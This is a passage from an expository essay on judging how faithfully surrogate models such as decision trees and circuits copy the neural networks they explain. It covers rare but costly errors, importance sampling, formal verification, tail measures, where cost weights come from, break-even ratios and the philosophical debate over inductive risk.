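These totals mostly reflect one task, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. Its prompts list which item is in which box, and the model has to name the item in a given box. In one model, a circuit found on questions about the first item scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. In a simpler task, which only required continuing a repeated sequence, all nine pairs worked in both directions.

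An average can hide a drop that large. If 1% of the test questions were about the eighth item and the rest were about the first, the circuit's average score would be 0.923 instead of 0.93. The usual methods for finding circuits make this worse, because they also use averages over prompts to select which connections to keep. A connection that matters only for rare prompts gets a low average and may be left out of the circuit.

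Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which connections matter for them, then finding a circuit for each group. For the seven pairs where neither circuit worked on the other variant, this grouping mostly put the two variants in different groups. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. A very rare variant might not form a group.

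### Searching instead of waiting

An evaluator who suspects where the costly errors are can test those inputs more often and correct for it afterwards. This is *importance sampling*. If p(x) is how often an input occurs in reality and q(x) is how often the evaluator tests it, then

**expected cost = the average, over inputs x drawn from q, of (p(x) / q(x)) · cost(x)**

Suppose the evaluator makes the driving surrogate's bad state come up in one test out of ten instead of one in 10,000. Each occurrence then counts for a thousandth as much, or 10 units. With 3,000 tests, the state comes up about 300 times, and the standard error is 0.055, about a tenth of the standard error from 30,000 random tests.

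It is hard to know which inputs to favour. Agents fail more often early in training, so Uesato and colleagues trained a network on those early failures to predict which starting conditions were dangerous. They then tested the finished agent on the conditions with the highest predicted risk. This found a fall after 33 episodes instead of 110,000 for a typical humanoid, and a crash after 5 episodes instead of 1,000 for a typical simulated car.

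Finding one failure is easier than estimating how often failures happen. To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three with 95% confidence, importance sampling needed 15,000 episodes on the humanoid task, compared with 510,000 for random sampling. On the driving task it needed 750, compared with 11,000. The method assumes that the finished agent fails in similar ways to its earlier versions. If the agent fails in a new way on inputs that the failure predictor rates as safe, the estimate will often be too low.

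The same approach might work for surrogates. VIPER produces a series of trees, and the states where the early trees disagree with the network could help predict where the final tree will. None of these studies tried this.

Recent work uses importance sampling to study rare outputs of language models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when they answered once, using the most likely word at each step. When they answered each question 10,000 times with some randomness, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the questions and Qwen to 63.9%. The small test with one answer per question did not show this difference, and a small test of two surrogates could also miss a difference between them.

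Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed by altering each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampling from the altered model, and correcting for the change. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. They mixed in some of the original model's predictions so that the altered model could produce every answer the original can. Otherwise, the estimate would miss some harmful answers.

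Importance sampling still needs examples of the rare event. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often small language models would output particular words whose true probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling did best overall, but they point out that it will probably give an estimate of zero if the search can't find an input that produces the word. They also tried measuring the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolating to more extreme values, which doesn't require an example and was more accurate than random sampling.

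In games, the search can directly target states where a bad action would do the most harm. In *Test Where Decisions Matter*, Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) rank states by how much the choice of action could change the best achievable chance of staying safe. This measure is close to VIPER's weight but uses safety instead of reward, and they calculate it for every state in a model of the environment, including states that no policy has visited. They test the policy in the top-ranked states, fix its actions there, and recalculate. If the policy would be safe enough even with the worst possible actions in all the untested states, they have proved it safe enough without testing those states.

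An evaluator could compare a surrogate with its oracle in the same order, which would put the driving surrogate's bad state near the top of the list however rarely it came up. Frequency can be a poor guide to importance. In *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020), Pouget, Chockler and colleagues simplified policies by replacing the least important decisions with a default action. When they ranked decisions by how often they came up, the simplified policies did not perform well. The main drawback of Pranger and colleagues' method is that it needs a complete model of the environment, which is rarely available outside games and simulations.

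### Checking every input

For a small enough surrogate, a verification tool can check every possible input. The best example is the 31-node toy Pong tree, which played perfectly in tests but had a starting position from which it lost. Bastani and colleagues had used 50 games to test the network that the tree copied. Even if they also tested the tree on 50 games, a perfect record would be consistent with a loss rate of up to about 6%.

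Bastani and colleagues then wrote the ball's movement, the tree's decisions and the claim that the player never loses as linear inequalities. They assumed the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and has a minimum vertical speed, so it must come back up within 40 steps unless the paddle misses it. If the tree keeps the ball in play for those 40 steps from every possible start, the same argument applies to the next 40, and so on forever.

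The tool found the losing start near the edge of the screen by searching for a starting state that made the claim false. Bastani and colleagues solved the problem by adding a question to the tree, and found that a slightly longer paddle would also solve it. Each check took less than five seconds.

This check covers whether the tree loses, not whether it agrees with the network. Checking agreement is much harder because the tool must also analyse the network. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) checked agreement for circuits in small image-recognition networks. They joined each circuit to its network so that both received the same image, then used a verification tool to check whether slight changes to the image could make their outputs differ by more than a set tolerance.

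Only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits chosen by testing sample images, depending on the dataset, stayed within the tolerance for all such small changes to the images. Circuits chosen with the verification tool always stayed within it and were only slightly larger. But finding each one took 3 to 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for the sampling method. Tools of this kind can't yet handle the largest models. The guarantee also covers only small changes to particular images, so a circuit that passes could still fail on an unusual image outside that set.

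### The worst case or the average

A tail measure, such as the maximum or a high percentile, stops many good results from hiding a bad one. But different tail measures can favour different surrogates. Compare the driving surrogate with one that makes frequent small errors:

| | Rare, costly errors | Frequent, small errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions with an error | 0.01% | 10% |
| Cost of each error | 10,000 | 10 |
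| Average cost per decision | 1 | 1 |
| 99th percentile of cost | 0 | 10 |
| Average cost of the worst 1% of decisions | 100 | 10 |
| Maximum cost | 10,000 | 10 |

The two surrogates have the same average, but the one with rare errors does better at the 99th percentile and the other does better on the last two rows. If losses add up, the average is the right measure and the two are equally good. If a single loss of 10,000 units would be ruinous, the maximum is more relevant. The average of the worst 1% is a reasonable compromise because, unlike the percentile, it reflects how bad the worst cases are. All of these figures depend on the evaluator knowing about the rare state.

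Tail measures are less useful when they rank errors by size instead of consequences, because the largest mismatch may be harmless. Under free mixing, the later-year circuit had a maximum divergence of 5.31, slightly more than the indirect object circuit's average. Yet its top answer on that input still matched the network's, so the mismatch wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted to know which year the network would choose. The maximum also tends to rise with more tests, so a surrogate can look worse only because someone tested it more thoroughly.

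A deliberate search for bad cases has a similar weakness. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that such searches can find cases too rare to occur in practice and miss others by searching the wrong inputs. The severity-weighted average avoids the first problem because it multiplies each error's severity by its frequency.

But Wu and Hilton point out that rare inputs can become much more common when conditions change, especially if someone is looking for inputs that cause failures. If the driving surrogate's bad state started to come up once in 100 decisions, its expected loss would rise from 1 unit to 100. When someone might exploit a surrogate's errors, an expected loss based on today's frequencies is too low, and the worst case deserves more weight.

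The two approaches also work well in sequence. An evaluator can search for the largest mismatches, set aside the harmless ones, and estimate how often the rest occur. The last step is sometimes unnecessary, because some mismatches are so easy to fix that they are worth fixing however rare they are. Bastani and colleagues didn't report how often the toy Pong ball would start in the losing position, but adding one question to the tree fixed the problem.

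## Who sets the cost of a disagreement, and can the weights be trusted?

Anyone who weights disagreements by cost must first find out what each one costs. In the comparison of two surrogates over 1,000 states, the costs were given. Surrogate A made 50 low-cost errors, and surrogate B made 5 high-cost ones.

Suppose those surrogates copy the policy of a self-driving car. A's errors are late lane changes on an empty road, and B's are failures to brake for a fallen tree. Only the ratio of the two costs affects the ranking, and A is the better surrogate only if failing to brake costs more than ten times as much as a late lane change. Four sources of costs might give these figures:

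| Source of costs | Late lane change | Failure to brake | Ratio | Better surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's Q-values | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | B |
| Oracle's action log-probabilities | 2.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | B |
| Table written by people | 1 | 200 | 200 | A |
| Harm measured on the road | $2 | No cases yet | Unknown | Unknown |

The figures are invented, but each row illustrates a real weakness of its source.

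### The oracle's own values

Q-values are convenient because many oracles compute them anyway, and they put every error in the same unit. Using them as weights assumes that the reward covers everything the evaluator cares about. The reward for Bastani and colleagues' cart-pole network didn't cover stability, meaning whether the network reliably brings the pole back to upright. The network got a perfect reward for keeping the pole above a certain height, but it wasn't stable, and neither was the tree copied from it. To get a stable tree, they had to copy a different controller, whose design guaranteed stability. Weights based on the first network's reward would not reflect any loss of stability that didn't let the pole fall.

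The Q-values also have to be accurate, but the evaluator gets them from the oracle, even for the situations the oracle understands least. In the table, the car has hardly ever met a fallen tree and wrongly estimates that driving on is almost as good as braking, so the disagreement gets a tiny weight.

Q-learning is a standard way to estimate Q-values from experience, and its theory suggests how hard they are to estimate in rare states. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) presents a guarantee for the version that keeps a separate value for each action in each state. Under this guarantee, the experience needed to make every value accurate grows roughly in proportion to 1/p, where p is the frequency of the rarest state-action pair.

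The pair matters because calculating a value gap requires the value of the surrogate's wrong action, which a competent driver almost never takes. If a fallen tree comes up once in 10,000 decisions, and the car drives on in one of every 100 such cases during training, the pair occurs once in a million decisions. The guarantee then requires about 10,000 times as much experience as it would if the rarest pair came up once in 100. If the car never drives on, no amount of experience is enough, and *The Efficacy of Pessimism in Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2022) points out that policies often rule out clearly bad actions.

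Neural networks don't store each value separately, so they can estimate unfamiliar cases from familiar ones. But *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) notes that errors count more in training when the data are more common, and that estimates for unfamiliar actions can be far off. Training error can be close to zero even when the values across all states are arbitrarily inaccurate, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

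*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) measured such errors in Amidar, an Atari game in which the player fills in lines on a board while avoiding enemies. In ordinary play, the network's value estimates had small errors, about as often too high as too low. In states that its own play would not reach, the estimates were always too high, and the errors were largest where the network played worst. In one example, filling in a single line before the game began cut the network's reward by about a factor of ten.

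An overestimate doesn't matter if it is the same for every action, because it cancels out of the value gap. *ADDQ* (2025) likewise argues that only local differences in overestimation harm the choice of actions. In an inventory management problem in *Q-Measure-Learning for Continuous State RL* (2026), the estimates were about 0.1 too high everywhere when training covered all the states, which would leave every gap correct. But when training covered only one corner of the state space, the estimates elsewhere became unreliable.

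The network's behaviour suggests that at least some of the differences between the values it gave to actions had the wrong sign. With some altered starts, it mostly stood still and often lost without filling in a single line. Networks trained on the same kinds of start earned 77% to 90% of the normal reward, so better actions were available, and this network had given them lower values than standing still. Witty and colleagues' figures don't establish this on their own, because they measure the value of the network's own play and could be explained by equal overestimates for all actions.

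More varied training helped. A network that began each training game with 50 random actions scored almost twice as much from the altered starts. But varied training can't help with situations that the training environment never produces. Duan, He and colleagues (2025), in *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*, tested a driving policy on combinations of vehicles that were absent from its training. The policy's Q-values for these combinations were similar to those for familiar traffic.

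An evaluator with a simulator can avoid this circularity by placing the car in front of the tree and playing out each action many times. If the total reward typically varies by 10 units from run to run, measuring the gap between two actions to within 1 unit takes about 800 runs of each. But the evaluator only needs to do this where the surrogate and the oracle disagree.

### When there are no Q-values

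Bastani and colleagues used action log-probabilities in place of Q-values for their toy Pong and cart-pole networks. They justify the substitution with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which a policy earns extra reward for keeping its choices varied. For a perfectly trained policy of this sort,

**log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)) / α**

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and α sets how much training rewards variety. The difference in log-probability is then the value gap in other units, and the units cancel when we take a ratio.

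A policy trained without that extra reward may not follow the formula. In the table, the car has practised lane changes so often that it makes its usual choice 95% of the time. It has rarely seen a fallen tree, so it brakes only 70% of the time. The weights are log(95/5) = 2.9 and log(70/30) = 0.8, so the dangerous state gets the smaller weight. The probabilities here measure how consistently the policy chooses one action, which depends on practice as well as on how much the choice matters.

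A language model that answers open questions usually has no Q-function, because there is no agreed reward for a good answer. It has a probability for each possible next word, so the same substitute is available, but it can be badly misleading. Suppose the model opens with "Hello" 99% of the time and "Hi" 1% of the time, and recommends one tablet 55% of the time and two tablets 45% of the time. The weights are 4.6 for the greeting and 0.2 for the dose, so a surrogate that changed the greeting would get 23 times the penalty of one that changed the dose.

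### Costs from people and from records

People can write a table of costs that includes things the reward leaves out, and anyone who disagrees with an entry can challenge it. But its writers have to foresee each kind of error, and a table with no entry for fallen trees is no better at handling them than an oracle that has never seen one. The writers also have to agree on the costs. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) quotes a textbook passage in which the statistician Jerzy Neyman calls the choice of which error is more important to avoid "a subjective matter". A lender might consider a wrongly encouraging explanation the worse error because it brings in hopeless applications, while applicants might care more about a wrongly discouraging one.

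An evaluator can measure harm by counting accidents, complaints or lost money. This seems more objective, but a rare error leaves no record until it has hurt someone, and some harms are never recorded. If a wrong explanation leads an applicant to believe that paying off a credit card won't help, the applicant may never reapply, and nobody records the loan that the bank would have approved. The records also need a common unit, so someone has to decide how many dollars an injury counts for, and the measure again depends on a table written by people.

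Comparing these sources is useful because they fail in different ways. If the oracle's Q-values imply a ratio of 2 and experienced drivers say 200, the Q-values may understate the danger of fallen trees, which is worth finding out regardless of which surrogate performs better.

### Reporting a break-even ratio

The evaluator doesn't have to settle on one weight. For two surrogates and two kinds of error, the evaluator can report the cost ratio at which the surrogates tie:

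**break-even ratio = (A's cheap errors − B's cheap errors) / (B's expensive errors − A's expensive errors)**

For the driving surrogates, the break-even ratio is (50 − 0) / (5 − 0) = 10. Someone who thinks failing to brake is 50 times as bad as a late lane change can therefore agree on A with someone who thinks it is 5,000 times as bad. The lender's $485 threshold for a mistake in the smaller group came from the same calculation. If one surrogate makes fewer errors of both kinds, there is no break-even point, and that surrogate is better however bad each kind of error is.

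The break-even ratio is only as reliable as the error counts used to calculate it. Five expensive errors in 1,000 random tests give a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 11.7 per 1,000 for the true rate. Even if the other count were exact, the break-even ratio could be anything from about 4 to 31. Someone who puts the cost ratio at 200 can still choose A, but someone who puts it at 15 needs more tests, because 15 falls within that range.

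The evaluator also has to sort the errors by severity before counting them. A late lane change just ahead of a truck, for example, belongs with the serious ones. With three kinds of error, there are two cost ratios and the break-even point becomes a line, and by 20 kinds the break-even is no longer a useful summary. The break-even ratio also only compares one surrogate with another, so it can't show whether either is good enough to use.

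### The freedom to pick a score

An adjustable weight makes it easier for evaluators to get the result they want. An evaluator who wants B to win can set the cost ratio at 5, and one who wants A to win can set it at 20. Both can find respectable reasons. The agreement rate fixes the ratio at 1 before anyone sees the results. This is probably the best argument for using it, although 1 is no easier to justify than 5 or 20. Evaluators who use the agreement rate are also still free to choose the inputs and, for circuits, the ablation method.

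*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) measured how much such freedom can matter. It tested whether two competent analysts using the same tool on the same model would report the same thing, using GPT-2 small and the indirect object task.

Mahale varied seven choices: the objective used to find the circuit, the type of ablation, the source of the replacement values, the score, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts, and the random sample of prompts. Each had between two and seven options, all taken from published software. One of the seven objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's rule for inclusion.

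A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, which requires documentation of a high-risk system's "general logic". The statement says whether the early, middle or late layers do most of the work, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. Nine statements are therefore possible. This is how often two analyses led to different ones:

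| What Mahale held fixed | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Score | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

If all nine statements were equally common, the figure would be about 89%. The most common statement, a distributed circuit in the early layers, came from 41.1% of the analyses. The next, a sparse circuit in the late layers, came from 28.5%. Mahale proposes that a statement is fit to file only if a large majority of defensible analyses support it. Even the most common statement fell far short of the loosest standard, 80%.

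The 73.2% figure probably overstates how much careful analysts would disagree. About a third of the circuits had only 10 of the network's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits were right only about half the time. An analyst would presumably not file a circuit that inaccurate. The 27.1% figure may be too low because it includes 2,692 circuits so large that they all produced the same statement. Among smaller circuits of equal size, the full statements differed in 34% to 58% of pairs. The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale has planned but not yet run a test on a second model.

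The percentages in the table are unweighted disagreement rates, so a change from "sparse" to "moderate" counts as much as a change from early layers to late ones, though the second would mislead a regulator more.

Mahale's study shows that analysts have plenty of freedom even without cost weights. It didn't vary the cost of errors, so it doesn't show how much the weights would add to the problem. It also suggests publishing the range of defensible cost ratios before computing any scores, as a safeguard. If the range is 20 to 500, surrogate A is better at every ratio. If it is 2 to 50, which surrogate is better depends on the ratio, and the evaluator should report that.

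Reporting the share of ratios at which A wins would be less reliable. A wins at 83% of the ratios from 2 to 50 if the evaluator spaces them evenly, but at 50% if each ratio is a fixed multiple of the last. A would therefore meet an 80% standard with the first spacing and miss it with the second, though the range is the same. Mahale's percentages similarly depend on which options are in the grid.

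### Should an evaluator consider costs at all?

Philosophers of science have debated a similar question since the 1950s. Rudner argues that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

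Whether an evaluator should declare a surrogate faithful enough to use depends on how serious its errors would be. Even 3,000 tests without an error can't rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000. That rate may be acceptable for a surrogate of a film recommender but unacceptable for a surrogate of a car. Evaluators can therefore consider the seriousness of errors when deciding how many tests to run.

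The case for including costs in the score itself has to come from what the surrogate is for. Rudner's argument doesn't establish it, because that argument depends on uncertainty. If an evaluator could test every input, they would know exactly where the surrogate and the model differ, but someone would still have to decide whether 50 late lane changes are worse than 5 failures to brake.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. The people who act on those probabilities should weigh the possible errors, since the same hypothesis can matter to many decisions with different stakes. For surrogates, this means reporting how often each kind of error occurs and how uncertain those rates are. The break-even ratio fits this approach well, because users can supply their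 own weights for each kind of error.

Rudner had anticipated the objection, and answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. This answer is not decisive, because a scientist can report a probability as an estimate without treating it as settled. But it has some force here, because a report of 5 serious errors per 1,000 decisions is right only if the evaluator tested the right inputs and sorted the errors correctly.

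Douglas (2000), in *Inductive risk and values in science*, uses studies of the pollutant dioxin to argue that the consequences of error can matter during the research as well as when someone accepts its conclusion. An evaluator has to decide whether to search for fallen trees, and whether a late swerve counts as a failure to brake. If missing a dangerous error would be much worse than wasting some tests, the evaluator has good reason to search harder. This doesn't justify overstating how often the error occurs, and importance sampling can correct the estimate for the extra tests.

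Leaving costs to users also works only if the users can choose. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions. An engineer choosing a surrogate can apply a personal cost ratio, but a regulator has to set one standard for everybody, and an applicant who gets a letter from a bank can't choose the surrogate. For such cases, Rudner advises stating precisely which value judgements the work contains, and publishing the cost ratio would do that.

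In *Model Evaluation: An Adequacy-for-Purpose View* (2020), Wendy Parker argues that scientists should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, which depends on who uses the model and how, as well as on its accuracy. A surrogate is a model of another model, so her argument applies to it too. The argument supports different weights for different users, and equal weights for someone who only wants to predict how often the surrogate will match the network. It doesn't settle whose purpose comes first when people have to share one explanation. If the break-even cost ratio is 10, a lender who sets the ratio at 3 and applicants who set it at 30 need different surrogates, and further testing can't determine which one they should share.
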